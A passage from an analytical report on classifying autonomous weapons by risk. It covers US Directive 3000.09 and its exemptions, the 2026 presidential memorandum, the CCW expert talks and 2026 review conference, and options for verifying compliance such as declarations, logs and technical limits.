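The mixed rule is more complicated, and a small difference in scoring can change the tier sharply. Suppose a second assessor gives the town a 3 instead of a 4 because some residents have left. Duration is then the only factor with a 4, so the six-hour flight falls from Unacceptable to Medium under the mixed rule, while the worst-factor rule would still ban it.

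Two assessors who score four factors are likely to differ on at least one. If they have an 80% chance of agreeing on each factor, and their disagreements are independent, they have a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of agreeing on all four. Not every difference changes the tier, but a scheme with sharp cut-offs between tiers needs scores that depend little on the assessor's opinion.

Drafters could define the matrix's scores by facts that assessors can check. Environment might score 4 whenever the search area contains an occupied home, and duration might score 4 whenever the weapon can run for more than an hour without a new human decision. The second assessor would have to give the town a 4 as long as anyone still lived there. Governments would still disagree about whether one hour was the right limit, but they could settle that when they wrote the rule instead of leaving it to a commander who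 wanted to launch.

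## Which armed forces already sort AI systems by risk?

The US military has sorted autonomous weapons since 2012, using a series of yes-or-no questions instead of scores or a matrix. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Some weapons need approval from senior officials, while the rest go through the ordinary process for developing and buying weapons. Panwar reads this as a two-level scheme.

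The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Panwar's hierarchy would prohibit a drone that hunts people without human approval, but under the directive such a drone could enter service if senior officials approved it and lawyers found it lawful. The 2023 version was still in force in mid-August 2026, although President Donald Trump had already ordered the Pentagon to update it by early September.

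### Which weapons count as autonomous?

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, and includes weapons that a supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select one target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to count.

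The anti-radar munition could count as autonomous or semi-autonomous. If it circles until any radar of a certain type begins transmitting, it is autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a class of target. If the crew launches it at a radar they have already located, it may count as semi-autonomous, but only if their tactics "maximize the probability" that the munition's sensor, once switched on, will find only that radar. The directive sets no minimum for that probability, so the classification depends partly on how carefully the crew plans the attack.

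A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the same senior approval as a fully autonomous one. This avoids a problem in Panwar's hierarchy, where a crew can change a weapon's risk level by switching modes. Drones with last-mile modules would probably count as semi-autonomous, since the software only homes in on a target that a person has already chosen. If the module could pick a new target after losing its radio link, the drone would count as autonomous.

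The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or any system that is not a weapon, so software that only advises commanders does not need this review.

### Who approves a weapon, and when?

A weapon that needs senior review must win unanimous approval from three officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

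At the development stage, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. They check that the weapon will let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that its design addresses the likelihood and consequences of failure, and that the developer has a plan for realistic tests. By the fielding stage, the developer must show that the tests covered what an enemy might do to the weapon, that operators have suitable training, and that someone is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or use that could make it fail.

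Formal development starts fairly late, at a decision point called Milestone B for major programmes and after a preliminary design review for others. Engineers can therefore build and try out early versions before senior officials have approved anything. But they cannot avoid the fielding review by calling a weapon a prototype, because fielding includes any operational use.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is central to the directive but has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The phrase does not require a person to approve each strike. Some officials might accept a supervisor who can stop the weapon, and others a commander who sets its limits before launch.

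### Which weapons are exempt?

The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft, or bases with people in them, by attacking materiel (military equipment) during sudden or massed attacks.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that attack materiel to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations.
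- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

Both defensive exemptions depend on human supervision, but the exemption for non-lethal force does not. No exemption covers a weapon that targets people, even a non-lethal one, unless the weapon is semi-autonomous. The directive therefore separates what a weapon targets from the kind of force it uses, which Panwar's scheme does not do.

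Applying the rules to some typical weapons gives these results:

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that searches for any radar of a certain type, to clear the way for crewed bombers | Yes | The operator chose only a class of target, and the attack is not local defence |
| Missile that homes in on a tank its operator chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects |
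| The same gun without a supervisor | Yes | Both defensive exemptions require supervision |
| Supervised sentry gun that selects and fires at people | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only materiel |
| Microwave device that stops truck engines without hurting anyone | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

An exempt weapon still needs tests and a legal review, and officials must document why it is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding. The exemption is a form of conditional tier because it also depends on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify it in a way that falls outside the exemption. If a gun is exempt because it shoots down missiles, for example, its crew could not set it to fire at people on a beach without that approval.

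The main weakness of the defensive exemptions is that they rely on human supervisors, who have the least time to notice a mistake and stop the weapon during sudden and massed attacks. The exemptions also apply whether or not civilians are nearby. A gun defending a base in a city, where missed shots and debris could fall on homes, qualifies as easily as one on a ship in empty sea.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is particularly broad because it does not require an attack to be local, sudden or massed, so the vehicles could be deep in enemy territory. On a generous reading, it might cover a supervised munition that destroys radars to protect uncrewed bombers, even though the same munition would need senior review if the bombers had crews. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but it has no members from outside the US government.

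### How time, place and predictability enter

The Department of Defense requires weapons to be designed to complete their engagements within the time and area that their commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or ask an operator for further input. The length of a mission does not determine who approves a weapon.

For the anti-radar munition over a town, a shut-off after either 20 minutes or six hours would meet this requirement, as long as it was what the commander wanted. The requirement ensures that commanders can limit the weapon but lets them choose the limit, however dangerous a long flight would be.

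The operating environment has more influence because it can limit what an approval covers. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its intended environment, algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the original approval. Commanders must also use each weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval. If officials had approved the munition only for the open sea, an army would have to seek their approval again before using it over towns. But if they had approved it for attacks on enemy radars without specifying where, both uses might be covered.

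The directive sets no numerical threshold for how predictable a weapon must be. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that it will work as expected against enemies who adapt, and the standard should reflect the harm that an unintended engagement could cause. Reviewers could therefore require 3,000 clean trials of a weapon with a large warhead and 300 of a less dangerous one, or accept 300 for both. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

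The Department of Defense also gives two terms its own meanings. "Unintended engagement" includes unacceptable levels of harm to people and objects near a target, so reviewers must consider people near a radar as well as the risk of hitting the wrong transmitter. "Minimizing" failures means reducing them to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. That definition is reasonable for an army, since the surest way to avoid all mistakes is not to use the weapon, but it leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

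| Factor | Does it affect who approves? | What must the design or tests show? | What change can require a new review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | No | The weapon works as expected in realistic conditions | Different algorithms or enemy countermeasures |
| Target | Yes, because most exemptions cover only materiel | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Different targets |
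| Duration of use | No | Engagements end within the intended time | None specifically, though a different mission might count |
| Operating environment | Only through the defence of bases and vehicles | Engagements stay within the intended area | A different environment |

Online learning does not automatically trigger a ban or a senior review, although substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms can. The directive treats the ability to change software as a safety feature, so developers must show before fielding that they can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Engineers must then test any changes to check that they have not weakened critical safety features.

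This would help with a flaw like the clothing pattern in Kwik's example, once someone had identified it. But the directive doesn't require commanders to stop using a weapon while engineers look for the cause.

### How legal reviews fit in

A legal review covers whether the law permits a weapon, while the senior review also covers whether its risks are acceptable. Lawyers might find, for example, that an anti-radar munition can be used lawfully at sea, but senior officials might still reject it because it could mistake an ally's radar for an enemy's.

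The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, so the treaty duty in Article 36 does not bind it. Pentagon policies nevertheless require a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon that it plans to buy or modify, including those exempt from senior review. Weapons that need senior approval get a preliminary legal review before formal development, when reviewers can identify problems while the design is still easy to change, and another before fielding, when they can consider test results.

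For these weapons, the same officials consider the legal findings, test plans and test results, so they can weigh questions that lawyers and engineers might otherwise treat separately, such as whether a 1% error rate is low enough for the places where the weapon will operate. Exempt weapons also get legal reviews and tests, but the directive does not require a senior group to consider the findings together.

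### Has the directive changed since 2023?

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. On 13 August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), still showed the January 2023 version with no changes. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

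The memorandum could lead to looser or stricter rules. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable. AI systems must be robust, which the White House defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside their intended operating conditions. If the Pentagon applied that definition strictly, it would have to reject recognition software like Shaya's, whose accuracy fell sharply in unfamiliar scenes.

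Shanahan told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that 90 days was tight but achievable if the changes were modest. Another commentator saw more continuity than change in the memorandum, noting that the Pentagon had already announced plans to update the directive. The privacy organisation EPIC was much more critical in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

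Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to warn about a revision that reduced testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. A country that hosted American forces might respond by restricting access to its bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing an accident.

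Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with new technology. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive has never before had a fixed schedule for revision. But frequent changes could make the standards harder to plan for, because a weapon can take years to develop and its designers might have to meet one set of rules before formal development and another before fielding.

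The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* and its "associated guidance". That phrase probably covers the separate framework for governing AI in national security that accompanied the 2024 memorandum, though Trump's text does not name it. Officials were to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems within the same 90 days.

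### How often do officials review or refuse a weapon?

There is no public count of senior reviews, approvals or refusals, and no public audit of how well the process works. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. The site suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had granted waivers.

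The absence of reviews may mean that the process discouraged developers from proposing risky weapons. It may also mean that they designed weapons to fit the exemptions, for example by having an operator select each target. That would be a success if operators made the decisions themselves, but not if they routinely accepted the software's suggestions. The number of reviews alone does not show which of these happened.

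The Pentagon has since disclosed even less. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that an official at a January 2023 briefing declined to say whether any weapon had been reviewed under the 2012 version of the directive. Officials again refused to discuss particular weapons later that year, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive.

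Armed forces have good reasons to keep some details secret, because an enemy who knew a weapon's test results could look for its weak points. But the Pentagon could publish yearly totals of approvals, refusals and waivers without describing any weapon. If the totals showed that officials approved every weapon they considered, people could at least ask whether developers withdrew bad proposals early or officials were too lenient.

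#### Waivers for urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", according to a March 2026 primer from the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers. The directive does not define that phrase or set a time limit for a waiver. Any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews can request one. If the need was urgent enough, an official could presumably request a waiver after a colleague had refused to approve the weapon.

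Human Rights Watch criticises the waiver as a loophole, though it covers only the senior approvals, not the separate requirements for testing and legal review. But developers are most likely to have cut their tests short when a wartime request is urgent, so the waiver can remove the senior officials' check when it is most useful.

The U.S. Congress has since passed a law requiring the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, explain the reasons, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The committees cannot stop the weapon from being used during those 30 days, and the public may never learn about the notice. There is no public record of how many waivers officials have granted, including in 2025 and 2026.

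### Can rules that a government writes for itself be trusted?

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Department of Defense. A foreign army that buys an American weapon does not have to follow it, although the under secretary for policy must approve the department's position on such sales. The Pentagon wrote the rules, applies them and decides how much to disclose. A president can also order a rewrite without a vote in Congress, as the 2026 memorandum showed.

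The case for the directive is that it applies to real weapons now and doesn't depend on governments agreeing on a treaty. Programme managers must either get senior approval for a weapon or document why it is exempt, however they buy it. If they leave this until the end, they may have spent years on a weapon that nobody will approve. One commentator told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version could even encourage development, because managers now know which criteria a weapon must meet.

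The lack of public data makes this argument hard to test. The directive adds work to a programme, but nobody outside the government can show that it has stopped a dangerous weapon or made one safer. Foreign governments have even less reason to rely on the directive, because they cannot see the conditions attached to an approval or know whether those conditions will still apply next year.

Putting the process into law would make it harder to relax. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association. If enacted, the bill would require weapons to let a person supervise them and stop an engagement, and to keep records of how they selected their targets. The scheme currently has no bans, but the bill would add one by prohibiting autonomous systems and AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear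 weapon.

The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted text that came largely from a bill by two Democratic senators. This suggests that a limited set of controls can win support from people who also want the military to adopt more AI.

The most useful addition to risk tiers may be a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Like the shared reports Kwik recommends, it could reveal flaws too rare for one unit to notice. Reports of near misses would add evidence before anyone was hurt. The repository would work only if units reported honestly, and a commander who expected punishment for an error might not report it.

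The bill would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With that cut, the office would struggle to test more weapons in more environments, even if the law required it.

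## What have states agreed about these factors?

States have agreed that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that complying with it requires both control and human judgement. Apart from the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, states have no binding rules on how predictable these weapons must be, what they may strike, or where and for how long they may operate.

The main talks take place under the CCW, the UN convention that also regulates landmines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all the parties, worked on "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of an agreement that may or may not be binding. The group adopted a text in September 2026, and in November the parties gave the group two more years.

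### Two tiers instead of a scale

Many of the governments that want a treaty favour the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict all the others. The ICRC published a version of it in May 2021 and explained it to the CCW experts that August in the *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2021). The prohibited tier would hold weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people. Four kinds of limit would apply to the rest:

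- The types of target, for example by allowing only objects that are military by nature.
- The duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can judge and control a specific attack.
- The situations of use, for example by allowing only those without civilians or civilian objects.
- The way people and the weapon interact, so that someone can supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off.

The proposal covers all four factors. It would ban some weapons based on their predictability and target, and regulate how an army may use the others based on target, duration of use and operating environment.

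A graded scale such as Panwar's hierarchy has several levels, and weapons with more dangerous features sit at higher levels, which are meant to bring stricter checks. The ICRC draws only one boundary, so a ship's missile-defence gun and the anti-radar munition would both be in the restricted tier, although the munition can do far more harm to civilians. The gun would easily meet the tier's limits. So would the munition on a 20-minute flight over empty sea, but a six-hour flight over a town would break them. That flight would be forbidden even though the munition would stay in the restricted tier, so the tier works much like a conditional permission.

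A single boundary gives diplomats less to argue about. But a graded scale could tell an official how much testing a weapon needs and who should approve it, and the proposal does not. It also does not put numbers on its limits, and the ICRC told the experts that its recommendations were not ready-made treaty text.

Armed forces already keep most autonomous weapons within limits like these, but the limits would constrain an army more than its current practice suggests if it plans to use the weapons for longer or in cities.

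In November 2025, 42 parties declared that the experts' draft followed the two-tier approach and was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland submitted the declaration in a *Working paper* (2025). The 42 included France, Germany and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or the United Kingdom.

### China's distinction

China proposed its own pair of categories in a working paper for the CCW experts in July 2022, which separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five basic characteristics:

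- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but people keep control of them and can suspend them at any time, and their use complies with IHL.

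If a weapon had to have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost no weapons. The anti-radar munition attacks only radars and does not learn, so it would be acceptable even over the town, provided the crew could recall it. A government could support such a ban while developing nearly any weapon it wanted. It would make no sense for any one characteristic to be enough either, because the ban would then cover everything that can kill, including rifles.

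The Chinese categories also rely heavily on an off switch, which jamming can disable. The five characteristics do not include how long or where a weapon is used. At a UN meeting in September 2026, China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate for further work, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It did not say where it would now set the boundary between its categories.

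### The draft of December 2025, factor by factor

Under their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, the experts worked from a draft that they kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was provisional, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was. How much it demanded of states depends on the verbs:

| Factor | What the draft prohibited | What states "should" do |
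|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Using a weapon whose effects in attack its users cannot anticipate and limit, as IHL requires in the circumstances | Test the weapon realistically, and stop it from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning |
| Target | Attacking civilians or civilian objects | Limit the types of target, and attack only "military objects" |
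| Duration of use | Nothing specific | Limit the duration, and build in timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |
| Operating environment | Nothing specific | Limit the area, and keep the weapon within a defined perimeter |

States should also limit the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself.

The middle column restates or applies existing IHL. Time and place matter there only through the phrase about circumstances. A crew that could not anticipate what its munition would hit during six hours over a town could not lawfully launch it there, though the same munition could still be lawful at sea. Like the ICRC's test, this one concerns the weapon's effects, but it does not require anyone to explain how the weapon works. A ship's gun with an opaque neural network could therefore pass the test if it were fired over empty sea.

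The right-hand column contains most of the detail, but its provisions are much weaker. A government could ignore every "should" without breaking a rule. Even a government that followed them all could set very loose limits, such as a duration of six hours rather than 20 minutes. The draft also said that states "must" take its prohibitions, requirements and measures into account when designing, developing and using weapons, but a government could consider a measure and still decide against it.

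In 2023 the same group had already concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Two and a half years later, the group had added detail to this advice but had not made it a requirement.

### What the ICRC wanted to add

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that in January 2026 some participants complained that the draft was missing earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. By July the chair had added requirements on all three and on explainability. The draft also no longer contained the restriction to military objects, which the ICRC regarded as a limit to military objectives by nature.

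The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) endorsed the July draft as a strong enough basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. The first would prohibit developing or using an autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. Its wording on triggers closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 ban. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The anti-radar munition would comply with both, which is why the ICRC also wants limits on time and place.

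Besides the difficulty of recognising wounded or surrendering soldiers, the ICRC gave two reasons that have little to do with the battlefield. Police forces could acquire weapons that target people, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals could also acquire these weapons. Better software would address neither concern, and might make the weapons more attractive to police, armed groups and criminals.

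When the chair presented a revised draft on 3 September, his list of the main changes included neither insertion, and by then delegations were arguing about what to remove from the text.

### What the final report lost

The chair removed a paragraph that told states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Most speakers were ready to accept the result, according to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Switzerland wanted to keep the logic of the two-tier approach and warned that any further deletion could jeopardize the whole package.

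Further deletions came the next day. The report bears the date of 4 September, although the session ran into the early hours of the 5th. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed these things:

- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
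- references to design and development
- the reference to ethical considerations
- international law other than IHL

The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats also forced out a requirement that people review targets selected by AI (IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). Ifeng's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that each country brought roughly ten lawyers to a closed meeting and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

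In *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the chair's June text and found that the ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited had been dropped. This may be the most serious loss for a scheme of risk tiers. The magazine found that the final report also omitted the limit on the number of engagements, the safeguard against changes to a weapon's targets or mission without human approval, and the review of modified weapons. Human Rights Watch finds that the report still restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL. If both accounts are right, the upper tier now contains only what IHL already forbids.

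#### The argument over predictability

Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied with definitions from AI and robotics, such as defining predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use. Türkiye called absolute predictability an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for predictability to be absolute.

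According to Hankyoreh 21, Israel opposed the draft ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. It argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use, noting that surprises are common in war. The United States called the provision redundant because another paragraph already limited these weapons to lawful uses. Austria was baffled by the opposition, because the provision had long been in the draft without objection and, in its view, fully reflected existing law.

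The draft demanded only as much foresight "as required by IHL", so it would not have forbidden an attack merely because something unexpected might happen. Israel is right that the law does not punish attackers for effects they honestly did not foresee, but an attacker who cannot predict roughly what a weapon will hit also cannot weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. The American objection is stronger, because the provision probably did restate a duty that states already have. Even so, it would have helped reviewers in practice, because they could ask the developer of an anti-radar munition to show how users will anticipate and limit its effects. With only "comply with IHL" to go on, a reviewer has no specific question to ask.

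#### Control, but whose?

Earlier drafts required "human judgement and control", but the final report requires "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan had resisted the new order because it could allow control without human involvement, and Human Rights Watch had urged the experts to put "human" before both nouns.

The difference matters for duration and place. Pakistan had used "judgement" to mean deciding whether a target is lawful and the expected harm acceptable, and "control" to mean the power to carry out that decision, for example by stopping an attack. On a loose reading of the new phrase, software that kept the munition inside its search area could count as control even if nobody could recall the munition.

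#### A definition based on capability

The experts did agree on which systems they were discussing. Paragraph 25 of the final report covers weapons and technological components that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. Hours before the report was adopted, the chair stated for the record that a system counts if it has this capability, whatever its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if its crew normally approved each strike.

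The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that attack planners have identified. The exception does not cover a class of targets, within which the system selects what to strike. The US directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in almost the same way.

All of this is advisory. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, that each "must" referred only to duties a state already had, and that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Other governments need not share that interpretation, but it shows that a state could agree to the report while conceding very little.

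### The November 2026 conference

The next decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. By Human Rights Watch's count in September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, and 70 of them were parties to the convention. Those 70 made up 55% of the 128 parties, which would be enough to win a majority vote but not to reach consensus.

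Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol, a binding treaty attached to the CCW. They proposed negotiating it for 25 days in 2027, building on the September text (Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

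Russia saw no convincing reason for any additional restriction or prohibition. It had told the September meeting that IHL already applied in full, that autonomous weapons had big advantages, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist. Other governments replied that the drafters of the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind.

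The talks overran into Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed overnight. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".

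The parties therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that the experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

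The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate matters as much for risk tiers as the loss of "negotiate", because prohibitions and restrictions are the two tiers. The experts may still write both into the instrument. But a government that wants neither can now point out that they are not in the mandate, and it can block the result in 2028 as easily as it could have in 2026.

States that have lost patience could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold takes as evidence of broad support for international controls. A treaty negotiated this way could include firm prohibitions from the start, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join, leaving them free to use those weapons.

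### Could anyone check compliance?

Suppose states did agree that the anti-radar munition may fly for 20 minutes over open sea and never over a town. An inspector who took one apart could establish only part of what matters:

| Factor | What an inspection can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | How one version of the software performs in agreed tests | Whether the army has since installed another version |
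| Target | Which signals the sensor can detect | Which target profiles the crew will load |
| Duration of use | How long the fuel lasts | How long the munition will fly without a new human decision |
| Operating environment | Whether the munition has a geofence | Where the crew will set it, or whether they will switch it on |

Inspectors can count missiles or test a factory for banned chemicals, but rules on autonomous weapons would often forbid a setting, which is harder to verify. A crew could show inspectors a munition set to require approval before each strike, then change the setting after the inspectors left. Inspectors also could not narrow their search to a few suspicious models because, as the ICRC points out, autonomy could be added to the critical functions of any weapon system.

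Networks make the task harder still. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari describes systems in which one sensor detects a target, a separate computer validates it and whichever launcher is available fires. The combination can change with each attack, so it may be impossible to tell in advance which parts make up the autonomous weapon. The earlier phrase "functionally integrated" would have covered only components that the weapon needs in order to work. Sari argues that "operating together" could include equipment that is not a weapon, merely because it may feed information into an attack. An inspector would have to examine the whole network at the moment of use.

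Because the definition is based on capability, a state cannot exempt a weapon by saying that its autonomous mode was switched off. But the definition determines only whether a weapon is covered, and whether a particular flight was permitted still depends on what the crew did.

The experts' texts did little about this. The December draft required states to investigate and report incidents through "effective internal mechanisms", but let them choose whether to exchange practices on legal reviews. Türkiye also put on record that nothing in the final report required a state to share source code or training data.

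#### Declarations

The easiest measure would be for governments to declare which of their weapons have an autonomous mode, what those weapons may attack, and the maximum time and area over which they may operate. Declarations reveal few secrets, and other governments can compare them with later events. If a state declared a 20-minute limit and a neighbour's radar then tracked one of that state's munitions for four hours, the neighbour could ask for an explanation.

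The state might have a good answer, because a radar track cannot show whether a person renewed the approval every 20 minutes. Outsiders can see how long a munition flew and where, but not who, if anyone, was deciding. This makes a false declaration about autonomy much safer for a state than one about range.

#### Logs

Logs could supply the missing evidence. "Traceability" was one of the words cut in September. The University of Nottingham's representative defined it as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The head of PEACEMOMO, a South Korean peace group that watched the talks, told Hankyoreh 21 that without traceability, people have less evidence when they try to find out what went wrong.

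A log could contain the software version, the target profile, the permitted area, and the time of each approval. To keep the log secret, the army could deposit only its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with an international body after each flight. Investigators would ask for the log only after a suspicious strike, and would use the code to check whether anyone had edited it since the deposit.

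Random checks could also catch a pattern of violations. Suppose an army flies 1,000 munitions and 20 exceed their time limit. If inspectors pick 100 logs at random, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the army withholds those 20 logs, the chance is zero. Inspectors could check for withheld logs by comparing the number of logs with the number of munitions missing from the army's stocks, though the army could blame any gap on crashes and jamming.

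Those excuses would sometimes be true. A loitering munition destroys its memory when it explodes, so it has to transmit its log first, and jamming may prevent that. A record kept at the launch site would survive, but it would show only the settings at launch.

A hash also cannot prove that the army recorded events truthfully in the log. A log of 18 approvals shows only that someone pressed a button 18 times. The timing might reveal more, since a person who approved each period within a second of the request can hardly have studied the situation.

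#### Technical limits

A third answer is to build the limit into the weapon. The best limits of this kind are physical, because no software update can remove them. A munition with fuel for 40 minutes cannot search for longer than that, and an inspector can check the limit by measuring the tank. But an army may need most of that fuel to reach a distant search area. If it uses the same munition close to the launch site, nearly all 40 minutes are left for searching.

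Timers, geofences and chips that run only approved software are more flexible but easier to defeat. A geofence works only if the weapon's location can be determined, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation signals. An approved-software chip protects against tampering by soldiers or thieves, but the government holds the keys and can approve any software. These devices are good at preventing accidents and disobedience within an army that means to comply, but they do much less against a state that has decided to cheat.

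#### Is an unverifiable rule worth having?

States have often accepted rules of war even though nobody can check compliance in advance. Neither the ban on attacking civilians nor the CCW's ban on blinding lasers has inspectors. Such rules still shape training, weapon design and criminal trials, and they give allies and the public a standard for judging an army's conduct. Logs would strengthen these rules even if only the army's own lawyers read the logs.

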